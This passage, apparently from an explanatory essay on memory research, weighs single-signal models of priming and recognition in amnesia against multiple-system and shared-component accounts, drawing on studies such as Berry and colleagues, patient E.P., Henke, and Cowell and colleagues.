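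Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, explained the same results with an *exemplar model*, in which people store individual patterns and no prototype. To classify a new pattern or recognise an old one, a person compares it with all the stored patterns and adds up the similarities. Such models usually set the similarity of two patterns at e^(−cd), where d is the distance between them and c is the sensitivity of the person's memory. If c is high, similarity falls steeply with distance, and a studied pattern stands out from a near copy. If c is low, the studied pattern and the copy seem almost equally familiar, but both still resemble the stored set more than a random scatter of dots does. Similarly, someone who vaguely remembers forty photographs of beaches can tell that a photograph shows a beach without knowing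 whether it was one of the forty.

Nosofsky and Zaki treated amnesia as low sensitivity, and their single-store model predicted both results well. They also reproduced the dissociation in people without brain damage by testing them after different delays, so that their memories had faded to different degrees. The scores closely matched those of Knowlton and Squire's patients and healthy participants. The experiment shows that this dissociation can appear without injury to either system, though a defender of two systems could reply that memory for particular patterns fades faster than knowledge of the category.

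The exemplar model is known to fit some data poorly. *Journey to the Center of the Category* explains that people often accept the prototype and its close neighbours much more readily than distant patterns. This would be expected if they compared each pattern with a stored average, whereas comparing it with the surrounding exemplars should produce a gentler decline in acceptance. Nosofsky and Zaki had noticed a similar discrepancy in their own analyses.

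Amnesia also impairs some kinds of classification. The patients in *Memory Processes in Classification Learning* (1994) classified dot patterns normally but had great difficulty learning to tell apart the paintings of three Italian Renaissance artists. Supporters of multiple memory systems could explain this by saying that the paintings require conscious memory, while supporters of a single system could say that they require that system to be more sensitive.

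### One signal and two amounts of noise

Christopher Berry, David Shanks and their colleagues developed a similar argument about priming. Their model uses *signal detection theory*, which treats a judgement as a comparison between a noisy quantity and a threshold. Berry, Shanks and colleagues (2012), in *Models of Recognition, Repetition Priming, and Fluency*, set out the model together with several rivals. Every item in a test has a memory strength, f, which averages zero for new items and is higher for studied ones. The same value of f enters both tasks:

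- In recognition, the person calls the item old if f + e₁ is above a threshold.
- In priming, the time the person takes to identify the item is b − sf + e₂.

Here b is the average time for a new item, s converts memory strength into time saved, and e₁ and e₂ are independent random noise. The average priming effect is therefore s multiplied by the average strength of the studied items.

In the model, priming usually has more noise than recognition. Ward, Berry and Shanks (2013), in *Age effects on explicit and implicit memory*, describe one reason to expect this. A recognition test has a right answer, so everyone has the same goal. But people asked to complete a word with whatever comes to mind can approach the task in many ways, and any completion is as good as another.

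An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose healthy people average 1.5 on the shared signal and amnesic patients average 0.5. Each person's test score is the signal plus noise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in recognition and 5 in priming. An experimenter tests 20 people from each group and compares the groups with a two-sided t-test at the 5 per cent level.

| | Recognition | Priming |
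|---|---|---|
| Healthy average | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Patient average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 5 |
| Standardised difference between groups | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a significant difference | 87% | 9.5% |

The patients have lost the same amount on both tests. But if the noise in the two tests is independent, about 79 per cent of such experiments will show a significant deficit in recognition and none in priming. An experimenter who then describes priming as "intact" is wrong. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the priming deficit, the experimenter would need nearly 400 people in each group.

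Differences in baseline performance, as well as noise, could produce this result with a single memory. *When Alcoholism Affects Memory Functions* (1995) suggests that healthy people's priming scores may be misleadingly low, because the gain from an earlier encounter also depends on how well a person does the task without it. Patients with a worse baseline might then improve as much as healthy people despite having a weaker memory.

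### The model and its rivals

*A Single-System Model Predicts Recognition Memory and Repetition Priming in Amnesia* (Berry, Kessels and colleagues, 2014) tested the model on 24 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, an unusually large group for this kind of research, and 24 healthy people. The participants looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each was larger than a shoebox. Later they saw fragments of old and new pictures and pressed a key to reveal more, in up to ten steps, until they could name the object. They then said whether they had seen it in the first part. The priming score was the number of steps that earlier exposure saved.

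The patients did worse on both measures. Their average recognition score, d′ (the distance between old and new items in units of noise), was 1.00, against 2.64 for the healthy group, and their average priming score was 0.35 steps, against 0.68. Their scores were therefore 38 per cent of the healthy group's for recognition and 51 per cent for priming, which are fairly similar proportions. The standardised differences between the groups differed much more, at 2.69 for recognition and 0.53 for priming, a ratio of about five to one, as in the invented example. Recognition was also the more reliable measure, with a correlation between scores on odd- and even-numbered trials of 0.91, against 0.56 for priming.

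The evidence for the priming deficit is weaker. The deficit was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.036), and only marginal after the researchers excluded people who had not made all four possible kinds of recognition response. If the true standardised difference is 0.53, a two-tailed test with groups of this size will fail to detect it more than half the time.

Defenders of separate systems can explain such a deficit by arguing that healthy people may deliberately recall the pictures to help them name the fragments, which patients cannot do. Ward and Shanks, working with Berry, had already looked for this effect. In one experiment with 107 people, they told some participants in advance whether the next picture was old or new. This should have made deliberate recall easier, but it made almost no difference to priming.

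The model also makes a more distinctive prediction. If one signal supports both tasks, people should need fewer fragments to name the pictures they then call old, even new pictures they mistakenly call old. The patients showed this pattern. The healthy group showed only a weak trend, perhaps because they made so few errors.

Berry and colleagues compared three models on these data: one with a single signal, one with two independent signals, and one with two signals that could be correlated. The correlated model includes the other two as special cases, so it can always fit at least as well. The researchers therefore scored the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each adjustable parameter. For the pooled data from all the patients, the correlated model led the single-signal model by a trivial 0.3 points, and its estimate of the correlation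 between the signals was 1, which makes them behave almost as one. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the single-signal model scored clearly better overall and was the best model for most individuals.

One can read too much into such results. Ward and colleagues fitted the same three models to data from 20 young and 20 older adults. The older group had significantly worse recognition. Their priming was also lower, but that difference became significant only when the researchers pooled several experiments. AIC clearly favoured the single-signal model in both groups because it was simpler. Before the penalty for complexity, both two-signal models fitted slightly better. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for choosing a model when nothing else separates the candidates, but it is weaker support than evidence that two-signal models predict something false.

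### Priming and memory for context

Evidence from recognition may not show that priming and conscious memory share a signal. Many researchers think that people recognise an item partly because it feels familiar, and that ease of processing helps to create that feeling. Priming tests measure the same ease of processing, so recognition and priming might be correlated because recognition relies on an implicit system.

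Lange, Berry and Hollins, in *Linking repetition priming, recognition, and source memory* (2019), therefore added a test of *source memory*, memory for the context in which a person encountered an item. Participants studied words at the top or bottom of a screen. At test they identified each word as it emerged from behind a mask, then said whether they had studied it and where it had appeared. Familiarity should not help much with the last question, because words from both positions are about equally familiar. In all four experiments, people identified words faster when they got the position right.

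The researchers then compared a single-signal model with one in which priming had an independent signal. This time both models had the same number of adjustable parameters, so neither gained from being simpler. In the final version of the models, AIC favoured the single-signal model by 261 and 308 points in the first two experiments. It favoured the separate-signal model by 77 points in the third, and the models tied in the fourth. The last two experiments measured priming in a separate phase and found a weaker link between priming and recognition.

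The single-signal model also had to be revised. The original version predicted that people who were confident but wrong about a word's position would have identified that word slowly, whereas they had identified it quickly. Lange and colleagues improved the fit by assuming that people's confidence about position depended on the recognition rating they had just given.

Lange and Berry (2021), in *Explaining the association between repetition priming and source memory*, tested that assumption by changing the task in stages.

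| Experiment | Change | Faster identification when position was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 71 ms |
| 2 | no recognition ratings | 82 ms |
| 3 | only old words, so no reason to judge whether a word is old | 173 ms |
| 4 | as in 3, with identification and position tested in separate phases | 62 ms |

The link between priming and source memory persisted through every change. But the link between quick identification and confident errors also persisted, so the recognition ratings could not have caused that link. The smaller effect in the fourth experiment fits Lange and Berry's view that two measurements of one signal agree less when people make them at different times. It would also fit the view that quickly identifying a word influences the next judgement.

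All four experiments count against a strict version of the two-system view, in which the strength of an item in one system is unrelated to its strength in the other. Few neuroscientists need to hold that version, because a person who pays close attention to a word may form a strong memory of it in both systems at once, and some words are probably more memorable than others in any system. Lange and colleagues say their design cannot test whether something could affect one kind of memory without affecting the other, which is the question that evidence from brain damage addresses.

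### Opposite deficits

A double dissociation is harder to explain with a single noisy signal. In the invented example, only about 1 per cent of experiments would find patients significantly worse at priming but not at recognition, because noise in a test can hide a deficit but rarely produces a spurious one. Still, researchers have found other ways opposite deficits can arise without a separate system for each task.

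The best-known demonstration is David Plaut's 1995 paper "Double dissociation without modularity". Plaut studied an artificial neural network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to pronounce words by way of their meanings. One set of connections turned the letters of a word into a rough version of its meaning, and another set, the "clean-up" connections, moved this towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Concrete words had several times as many features of meaning as abstract words.

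Damage to the connections that led from letters to meaning harmed the reading of abstract words more, because the clean-up connections could restore the richer meanings of concrete words from fragments. Severe damage to the clean-up connections harmed the reading of concrete words more, because those words had come to depend on them. Both kinds of word used all of the connections, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the network had a separate system for each kind. The double dissociation did show that the two sets of connections do different jobs, though neither job was reading one kind of word. Researchers who disable parts of a language model to distinguish its abilities can make the same mistake.

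Plaut also compared many random lesions of the same size in the same part of the network. Their effects varied widely, so a researcher who selects the most striking cases may find opposite deficits partly by chance. This is a concern for human studies that rest on one patient. Berry and colleagues point out that later research did not confirm the conclusion drawn from M.S., the man with a visual-cortex injury who had lost priming but not recognition. Annette Kinder and Shanks built a network with a single memory representation that reproduced both his deficit and the opposite deficit seen in amnesia.

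In 1988 John Dunn and Kim Kirsner asked what pattern of scores a single process could not produce. They assumed only that as the process gets stronger, each score either always rises or always falls. The two scores can move in opposite directions, so a single process can produce a double dissociation. For example, people who hurry are faster but less accurate. If two groups differ only in how much they hurry, one will be slower and the other less accurate.

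Dunn and Kirsner therefore proposed a stricter criterion, *reversed association*, in which two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. Suppose recognition scores in three conditions are 40, 60 and 80, and the matching priming scores are 10, 30 and 20. Both scores rise from the first condition to the second, but recognition rises and priming falls from the second to the third. This could not happen if both scores depended on one process in the way Dunn and Kirsner assumed.

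*State-trace analysis* applies the same reasoning to a graph. The researcher plots one score against the other for every condition and checks whether all the points could lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls. The shape of the curve does not otherwise matter, which removes the worry that one test is just harder or less sensitive. Random error can push points off the curve, so the analysis needs a statistical test.

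Two memory systems that always strengthen and weaken together would also put every point on one curve, so a single curve does not prove that there is only one system. Points off the curve show that at least two things varied, but one of them might be attention or caution rather than a second memory system.

So far this stricter test has not produced a clear case for two systems. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) describes a state-trace analysis that found no sign of a second dimension when people reported whether they remembered the moment they had studied an item or simply knew that it was old. The paper also describes reversed associations between priming and recollection, in experiments where intending to retrieve the item had opposite effects on the two. It calls these reversed associations a challenge to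 single-system models, but attempts to repeat them have had mixed success.

A related claim, that studying an item for longer improves recognition but reduces priming, has less support. Berry, Ward and Shanks (2017), in *Does Study Duration Have Opposite Effects on Recognition and Repetition Priming*, ran seven experiments with study times from 40 to 2,250 milliseconds. Longer study improved recognition in every experiment, and it either had no detectable effect on priming or improved it by a smaller amount.

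### Patient E.P.

The hardest case for the single-signal model is E.P., whose amnesia was even worse than H.M.'s. Squire's group showed him the same dot pattern 40 times in a row, and a few minutes later he recognised it no better than chance, while healthy people were right about 95 per cent of the time. Stephan Hamann and Squire reported in 1997 that his recognition of words was also at chance, but his priming for words was normal.

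Noise cannot explain why E.P. showed normal priming when his recognition was at chance. In the single-signal model, recognition at chance means that the average difference in strength between studied and new items is zero. The average priming effect is s multiplied by this difference, so it should also be zero. More noise would make E.P.'s priming scores more scattered, but it would not raise their average to a normal level.

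Defenders of one system have had more success explaining another of E.P.'s abilities, his near-normal classification of dot patterns. Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training*, told healthy students that they had seen patterns flashed too briefly to notice. No patterns had been shown, but the students still classified the test items well above chance. The test patterns that belonged to the category resembled one another, so the students could work out the category during the test. E.P. may have done the same, using only his short-term memory. This explanation does not work for priming, because a priming test compares studied items with new ones, and anything learned during the test should help with both.

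Another possible reply is that E.P. had a faint memory that the recognition tests missed, and that it had an unusually large effect on his speed or accuracy. The model permits this because s can differ from person to person, so someone with very poor recognition could still have substantial priming. But no value of s would produce priming if E.P.'s memory strength was zero, and if it was close to zero, s would have to be implausibly large for his priming to match that of people who recognised most of the items.

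The evidence comes from more than one man. Levy, Stark and Squire, in *Intact conceptual priming in the absence of declarative memory* (2004), tested five memory-impaired patients on priming that depends on meaning. In one task, a person reads "tent" and later says the first word that "canvas" brings to mind. All five patients had intact priming. Not every patient's recognition was at chance, so a single noisy signal might produce this result, but the result makes a peculiarity of E.P.'s brain a less likely explanation.

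Three of the Korsakoff patients tested by Berry and colleagues also recognised pictures at or near chance, and their average priming score was 0.59, not far below the healthy average of 0.68. The model with two independent signals fit two of them best and the single-signal model fit the third best, all by small margins. For the group as a whole, the single-signal model predicted more recognition and less priming than the patients showed. The researchers describe patients like E.P. as "particularly challenging for single-system accounts", and their own data show a milder version of the problem.

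### How much of the division survives

The criticism most weakens studies that found a significant deficit on one test but not on another, and then treated the second ability as intact. Some may be right, but with small groups and an unreliable priming test, they are weak evidence that amnesia leaves priming untouched. The link between priming and source memory also makes it unlikely that the two are entirely independent.

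A single signal nevertheless explains E.P. poorly, and the models that support it are too narrow to replace the wider classification. They do not explain how Boswell learned motor skills normally despite his severe amnesia. A weaker general memory also does not explain why patients with Parkinson's disease could remember the weather game but not learn to play it, even if problems with reasoning account for part of their difficulty. Most plausibly, priming and recognition rely on at least partly different processes, whose strengths usually rise and fall together because both depend on the same moment of attention. The model with correlated signals describes this arrangement. Its extra parameters are a disadvantage in studies of healthy people, where one signal does nearly as well, but they are worth having if the model must also fit E.P.

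A more reliable priming test could settle more of the dispute. In Lange and Berry's first experiment, each person identified 352 words, and priming and recognition were equally reliable, with correlations of 0.90 between halves of the test. Poor reliability is therefore a correctable fault of particular priming tests. If patients with recognition at chance still showed normal priming on a test this reliable, defenders of a single signal could no longer attribute the result to noise.

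## The case for shared components instead of systems

Some researchers agree that memory has separate parts but think the standard classification divides it in the wrong places. They argue that recalling a word, recognising it and completing a fragment of it each use several smaller components, and that one component can contribute to more than one of the standard kinds of memory. On this view, a dissociation shows that two tasks differ in at least one component, and that difference may be unrelated to whether the memory is conscious.

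### Perceptual and conceptual tests

The idea grew partly out of the psychologist Larry Jacoby's experiments on students, as Roediger recounts in *Larry Jacoby* (2026). In one, published with Mark Dallas in 1981, students answered a question about each word in a list. Some questions were about the word's letters and others about its meaning, such as whether it named something found in a house. Among words where the answer was yes, students later recognised 51 per cent after a question about letters and 95 per cent after one about meaning. The students also tried to identify words flashed for about 35 milliseconds. Having seen a word before improved identification by 13 percentage points after a question about letters and 15 after one about meaning. The type of question therefore had a large effect on recognition but hardly any on identification, a dissociation much like the one in amnesia,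 but in people with healthy brains.

In 1983 Jacoby found that how students had studied a word affected the two tests in opposite ways. Students said a word such as "cold" aloud after seeing it alone, after seeing it next to its opposite, or after seeing only "hot" and working out the opposite themselves. When the words were later flashed, they identified 82, 75 and 67 per cent of them respectively, against 60 per cent of new words. Recognition followed the reverse order and was best for the words they had worked out. Jacoby argued that identifying a flashed word relies on perceptual processing, which benefits from having seen the word, while recognition relies more on processing its meaning.

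Two memory systems would explain these results equally well, because the test that asked students to remember was also the one that depended on meaning. Roediger's student Teresa Blaxton separated the two factors in 1989. She presented words in print or aloud and then gave four tests, shown below for the studied word "hemlock".

| Test | Asks people to remember the list? | Relies mainly on | Better after print than speech? |
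|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the words freely | yes | meaning | no |
| Recall a word that looks and sounds like "hamhock" | yes | appearance | yes |
| Say what Socrates drank at his execution | no | meaning | no |
| Complete a fragment of "hemlock" | no | appearance | yes |

The results differed between tests that relied on appearance and tests that relied on meaning, whether or not people were trying to remember the list.

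Roediger complains that supporters of memory systems absorbed such results by adding another system. In 1990, after researchers had found dissociations that followed the line between perception and meaning, Tulving and Schacter proposed the perceptual system that appears in their later list of five. Jacoby remarked to Roediger that "Tulving and Schacter have discovered the perceptual system". The brain scans and the case of M.S. do give the new system some independent support. But Jacoby had a point, because if the tissue that people use to see a word also makes the word easier to see the next time, it is unclear why that tissue should count as a memory system as well as part of vision.

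The processing account explains results from students better than results from patients with amnesia. Levy, Stark and Squire found that priming that depends on meaning was intact in all five of their patients, which should not happen if amnesia is a loss of conceptual processing. The account also cannot easily explain why Graf, Squire and Mandler's patients completed the same word stems normally under one set of instructions and poorly under the other. The injury must affect something else about recollection.

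### Associations without awareness

Katharina Henke, a psychologist at the University of Bern, thinks the vulnerable part is the rapid learning of associations. In *A model for memory systems based on processing modes rather than consciousness* (2010), she argued that consciousness is a poor way to divide memory because the hippocampus supports such learning whether or not people are conscious of it. *Hippocampus Is Place of Interaction between Unconscious and Conscious Memories* lists the three variables her model uses instead to divide memory into three main groups: how quickly a person encodes something, whether the memory is flexible or rigid, and whether it concerns a single item or an association.

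- The hippocampus, working with the neocortex, quickly forms flexible associations, such as who sat next to whom at a dinner.
- The basal ganglia (which include the striatum), the cerebellum and the neocortex slowly form rigid associations, such as habits and conditioned blinks.
- The neocortex and the cortex near the hippocampus quickly encode single items, which produces both priming and the feeling that something is familiar.

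The last group crosses the standard boundary, because most classifications count priming as nondeclarative and place recognition by familiarity on the declarative side.

Henke's group tested the model on 11 amnesic patients and 11 healthy people by flashing words too briefly to be seen. The two groups did equally well when tested on single words. When the words were flashed in pairs, only the healthy group later showed any sign of having linked them, and they needed nine exposures. Three patients performed normally on the pairs, which the researchers attributed to surviving hippocampal tissue. The result favours Henke's division, but the groups were small, and the researchers explained the three exceptions after seeing the results. In *Larger capacity for unconscious versus conscious episodic memory*, Schneider, Züst and colleagues also report that the hippocampus supports encoding and retrieval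 with and without consciousness, and that being conscious of an episode recruits additional brain regions.

The best-known evidence of this kind came earlier, in 1999, when Marvin Chun and Elizabeth Phelps gave amnesic patients a visual search task. On each trial, a person looks for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements of letters recur during the session, with the T in the same place. Healthy people come to find the T faster in these arrangements, usually without noticing the repetition, an effect called *contextual cueing*. The amnesic patients became faster at the task overall, as expected if amnesia spares skills, but they were no faster with repeated arrangements than with new ones. The standard classification predicts normal learning here, because the task doesn't require recollection.

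Squire and Joseph Manns replied with an experiment comparing two groups of patients. *Medial temporal lobe-dependent repetition suppression and enhancement* reports that patients with damage confined to the hippocampus benefited from the repeated arrangements, but those with wider medial temporal damage did not. This weakens the case that contextual cueing needs the hippocampus. It gives less support to the claim that the medial temporal lobe as a whole serves only declarative memory, unless the wider damage also extended beyond that lobe. Some brain-scan studies point to the hippocampus and others to the cortex beside it. There is also evidence that some people notice the repetition, in which case the learning may not be wholly unconscious.

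Contextual cueing is also an awkward example for Henke. People adapt poorly when the T moves to a new place in a familiar arrangement, but a hippocampal memory should be flexible. *Why Are Acquired Search-Guiding Context Memories Resistant to Updating?* suggests that a more rigid memory in the neighbouring cortex may dominate. *Contextual cueing of visual search* proposes instead that people learn an efficient general way of moving their eyes and don't remember particular arrangements, which would make the effect a procedural skill. But it also proposes that the hippocampus contributes early in learning such skills, so the task would still cross the old boundary between memory systems.

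Eye movements provide a second line of evidence. According to *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, when one object in a familiar scene has moved, healthy people look longer at the change, even when they are not aware of it. Amnesic patients do not, but they do look less at scenes repeated without changes, as healthy people do. This would be expected if the patients had stored the objects but not the relations between them.

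Squire disputed the claim about awareness. According to Technology Networks' *New Insights on How Memory Works*, he set out to test whether the medial temporal lobe is needed for conscious knowledge or for learning relations of any kind. He and Christine Smith showed people altered scenes, then asked what had changed and where. Healthy people looked longer at the altered region only when they could answer both questions. Patients rarely could, but when they could, they also looked longer at that region. If this result is right, the earlier experiments may have missed knowledge that participants had but did not report. The result does not explain how people learned invisible word pairs, since they had nothing to report.

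### Perception and short delays

Other evidence comes from tasks that barely involve long-term memory. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* (Hawkins and Yonelinas, 2024) reviews experiments in which monkeys had to pick the odd one out from several pictures shown together. Any picture could be the odd one, so remembering which had earned a reward before did not help. Monkeys with damage to the perirhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus, could still pick out an odd colour or size but had trouble recognising an object from different angles.

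Studies of people found a similar division by subject matter. Patients with damage confined to the hippocampus struggled to tell similar scenes apart, while those whose damage also included the perirhinal cortex struggled with objects and faces as well. Both groups usually succeeded when a simple feature such as colour gave the answer. *Abnormal categorization and perceptual learning in patients with hippocampal damage* (2006) reports trouble with two kinds of learning that the standard theory assigns to other parts of the brain, and suggests that the kind of material may also matter in tests of nondeclarative learning.

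Damage to the medial temporal lobe can also impair memory over a few seconds. Ingrid Olson and colleagues showed patients squares in three or six places and, four seconds later, asked which square had disappeared. The patients did worse than healthy people even with three squares, but performed normally when there was no delay. In a later experiment, the same researchers showed patients three objects one after another in different places on a grid. After one or eight seconds, the patients remembered the objects and the places normally but were poor at remembering which object had been where.

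Supporters of separate systems have several replies. One, from an article on EncycloReader, is that patients with damage only to the medial temporal lobe have passed difficult tests of telling similar images apart, so those who fail may also have damage further to the side. This explanation is plausible for people whose injuries came from disease. It is harder to apply to monkeys with deliberate lesions, though the temporal stem experiments showed that surgery can accidentally disturb vision.

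Squire's group has argued that a test can exceed the capacity of working memory even if it lasts only a second, in which case healthy people also use long-term memory. H.M. failed at seven digits for the same reason. Carolyn Cave and Squire found that six patients with hippocampal damage had a normal digit span, and remembered the position of a dot normally until the delay reached 24 seconds. Another patient, Jon, whose hippocampus was damaged around birth, remembered combinations of colours and shapes at least as well as healthy people. Hawkins and Yonelinas suggest that his brain may have reorganised itself in infancy.

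These replies probably account for some of the deficits, but probably not all, because patients in several of the experiments failed with one kind of material and succeeded with another of similar length and delay. Hawkins and Yonelinas consider it "untenable" that the medial temporal lobe serves only long-term memory. They also report a result that complicates their own labels. In long-term memory, hippocampal damage mainly impairs recollection of details and often spares familiarity. But when patients compared two images about a second apart, they could still identify a specific change but lost the vaguer sense that something was different. If the hippocampus were simply the site of recollection, we would expect the opposite.

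### Operations and content

In *Memory Systems, Processing Modes, and Components* (2013), Roberto Cabeza and Morris Moscovitch developed a framework that allows for such results. They hold that each task recruits a temporary combination of the brain's many processing components, and that two tasks are related to the extent that they share components. Suppose recalling a story uses components A, B and C, recognising a face uses B and D, and judging whether two landscapes match uses C and E. Damage to B would impair story recall and face recognition, while damage to C would impair story recall and landscape matching. Someone who had seen only a patient with damage to B might group story recall and face recognition as "memory" and call landscape matching "perception", but a patient with damage to C would not fit those categories.

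Cabeza and Moscovitch say that behaviour alone could not decide between systems, processing modes and components, and that two decades of brain imaging favour components. Imaging shows which regions different tasks have in common but, as with the scans of priming, activity does not prove that a task needs a region. Roediger's complaint about systems could also be made about components. A researcher who can add a component for every new dissociation can explain anything, so components need to be defined independently of the results they are supposed to explain.

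Cowell, Barense and Sadil (2019), in *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory*, try to provide such definitions by separating two things that a word like "recollection" combines. An *operation* is a computation the brain performs. A *representation* is a pattern of neural activity that stands for something, such as the colour red or a conversation in a particular room. They describe recollection as an operation called *pattern completion*, in which part of a stored pattern brings back the rest, applied to one kind of content, arbitrary associations between complex things. For example, the smell of floor polish might bring back a classroom, a teacher and a particular afternoon.

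Some proponents of shared components think that saying "the hippocampus performs recollection" explains little, because recollection is what needs explaining. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher William Bechtel. Some nineteenth-century physiologists tried to explain fermentation by describing smaller fermentations inside it. Chemists made progress by identifying changes to particular groups of atoms, which were not themselves fermentation.

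Cowell and colleagues propose that a memory's content, rather than the operation performed on it, determines which region it depends on. Visual information passes through a series of areas that represent increasingly complex combinations: lines and colours, then parts of objects, then whole objects, and finally, in the hippocampus, objects together with their place, time and context. They call this complexity *dimensionality*. Pattern completion could occur at any stage. Testing this proposal against the view that each region has its own operation requires varying the operation and the content separately.

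| Operation | Single items | Associations between complex things |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern from part of it | recalling an object from a fragment of its picture | recalling a scene from a fragment of its picture |
| Judging the strength of a memory | noticing that an object is familiar | noticing that a familiar object is in a new place |

If the operation determines which brain region a task needs, only the two tasks in the top row should need the hippocampus. If the content determines it, only the tasks in the right-hand column should. Most earlier research had compared only the bottom-left task with the top-right one, and the two theories make the same predictions for those tasks.

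One imaging experiment compared the two tasks in the top row. People studied pictures of objects and scenes, then saw a small circular patch of each picture and tried to recall the whole. Recalling scenes activated the hippocampus, while recalling objects activated areas of the neocortex that process objects, with no detectable hippocampal activity. An analysis of how activity spread during object recall found that it ran from the neocortex to the hippocampus, which is evidence against the possibility that the hippocampus triggered the recall without showing up on the scan. In another experiment, people learned to associate an orientation with a colour in the early visual cortex, and the association lasted three to five months.

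The evidence for the bottom row is weaker and comes largely from rats, which explore new things more than familiar ones. Rats with hippocampal damage usually notice a new object but often fail to notice that a familiar one has moved. Cowell and colleagues acknowledge that a rat might complete a pattern even though the task doesn't require it.

### Recollection and priming redescribed

Recalling an object from a patch of its picture looks like priming, and Cowell and colleagues agree that it is. They can therefore explain the word-stem experiments that were a problem for the processing account. Someone who sees MOT and says "motel" because it comes to mind is completing a pattern using links between the parts of the word, and the neocortex can store those links. Someone who tries to recall a word from the list needs a link between "motel" and the occasion when the list appeared. Amnesia destroys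 links to the occasion but spares links within the word. Both tasks may use the same operation, although the standard classification assigns them to different memory systems.

However, priming and recollection do not always share an operation. Some priming seems to occur because the neurons that respond to an item become more selective, or because a pathway responds more readily, and neither involves filling in a missing part. Cowell and colleagues conclude that "priming" also names a mixture, which further splits a category created by the first division of memory.

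The same findings can often support either classification. People who have seen a clear photograph can later identify a degraded version that would otherwise look like meaningless blotches. Amnesic patients improve as much as healthy people, even when they barely remember the pictures. Squire's group took this as evidence of a long-lasting nondeclarative memory. Cowell and colleagues cite a similar task as an example of pattern completion with simple content. Results can separate the two views only when content and awareness don't follow their usual pairing, as when people learn associations unconsciously. Researchers dispute these results most.

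Dimensionality also makes the theory somewhat harder to refute. Two imaging studies found hippocampal involvement with very simple stimuli, tones paired with striped patterns in one and sequences of bright circles in the other. Cowell and colleagues answer that linking a sound to a sight, or remembering an order of positions, is high-dimensional even if each stimulus is simple. This is reasonable, but they offered it after the results were known. They recommend varying complexity in steps and predicting a gradual shift from one region to the next, because a failure of that prediction would be harder to explain away. Other evidence is mixed. In one study, damage to the medial temporal lobe reduced both recollection and familiarity for words but only recollection for faces, so both the process and the material seemed to matter.

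Their argument is narrower than the classification they criticise. They compare only two operations and two levels of content, and they suspect that operations matter more within the hippocampus, where one part seems to keep similar memories distinct and another to complete partial ones. They do not try to explain why some memories are conscious and others are not, or how people learn skills such as riding a bicycle.

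### The knowledge in a skill

The philosopher Jason Stanley and the neurologist John Krakauer challenge the procedural side of the division. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), they argue that H.M. did not acquire a motor skill in the ordinary sense. They point out that a skilled person knows what to do to begin an action and can choose whether to perform it well, as a clown does when tripping on purpose. A tennis player must know which shots are possible and when to use them. H.M. could not retain this sort of knowledge about mirror drawing, so someone had to tell him what to do at each session.

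Stanley and Krakauer think the improvement was in *motor acuity*, the precision with which a person carries out a movement once they have selected it. They compare it to the improvement people show when they practise judging the angle of a line, which can happen without attention and which nobody would call a skill. A skill such as tennis requires both acuity and knowledge, and both grow with practice. On their account, neuroscientists noticed that one part of skill does not need factual knowledge and wrongly concluded that skill as a whole does not need it.

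A supporter of procedural memory can answer that the instructions do not explain H.M.'s progress. If he received them at every session, they could get him started on the third day but could not make him better than he had been on the first. Stanley and Krakauer can accept this, because the improvement was in acuity. They also count as knowledge some things a person cannot put into words, whereas declarative memory, as Squire uses the term, is open to conscious recall. Their argument is therefore stronger against equating procedural memory with skill than against the claim that amnesia spares a kind of learning.

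Mirror drawing may be a poor example of motor acuity. When people's movements miss a target, they automatically adjust the next movement in the opposite direction. In a mirror-reversed task, that adjustment makes the error larger. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* therefore treats H.M.'s success as a puzzle, since he presumably could not rely on a remembered strategy. In healthy people, the unhelpful adjustment gradually weakened over several days of practice, though the amount varied widely from person to person. Mirror drawing, the task that introduced procedural memory to neuroscience, may therefore involve at least two opposing processes.

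Other tests of procedural learning are mixed as well. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes an experiment in which 20 patients and 14 healthy people moved a cursor to whichever of four circles turned red. Both groups became faster when the sequence of positions repeated, but the patients improved less and made more errors. The experimenters attributed the difference to the spatial part of the task. Some participants also noticed that the sequence was not random, so conscious memory may have helped the healthy group.

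### Revising the first division

These critics question whether being conscious, or being a skill, is the property that best predicts which performances an injury will affect. None of them wants to return to a single faculty of memory. They can explain the opposite deficits in the weather game by saying that remembering the training and learning to forecast rely on different components.

E.P.'s inflexible learning can support more than one way of categorizing memory. Squire took it as evidence that E.P. had not learned declaratively. It also fits Henke's model, which keeps the distinction between flexible and rigid memories and drops only the requirement that flexible ones be conscious. *A neurobiology of learning beyond the declarative non-declarative distinction* goes further and describes amnesia as the loss of the ability to learn unique combinations of stimuli. This description fits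 what H.M. could not do at lunch. Unlike "loss of declarative memory", it also predicts difficulty with the repeated displays in Chun and Phelps's experiment.

The division between declarative and nondeclarative memory was still an improvement. It gave researchers reason to expect that patients with severe amnesia would learn to read mirror-reversed words, and the idea of a single memory faculty did not. It also made the later criticism possible. Chun and Phelps's result was surprising only because the classification implied that unconscious learning should be normal in amnesia, and Cowell and colleagues could not have divided recollection further if others had not first separated it from priming and familiarity. A classification can therefore improve on its predecessor and still group together things that later experiments will separate.

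A memory label can also remain useful to doctors and patients even if it doesn't describe what a brain region does. Cowell and colleagues object to using "recollection" as the name of a brain region's function, but they would keep the word for what patients and doctors talk about, since losing the ability to recollect can be devastating whatever its components are. Similarly, "declarative memory" may be precise enough for a doctor who needs to know whether a patient will remember to take a medicine, but a researcher who uses it to predict whether the patient can tell two similar landscapes apart will get the wrong prediction or none.

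## When separate mechanisms justify separate categories

Supporters of memory systems and supporters of shared components disagree about where memory divides, but both treat different mechanisms as a reason for different categories. Different mechanisms don't always justify different categories. A car's brakes and headlights can fail independently, but nobody concludes that a car is two kinds of thing. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver (2004) tried to work out when the inference is sound, using memory as his example of a case where neuroscientists accept it.

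### The argument for two kinds of memory

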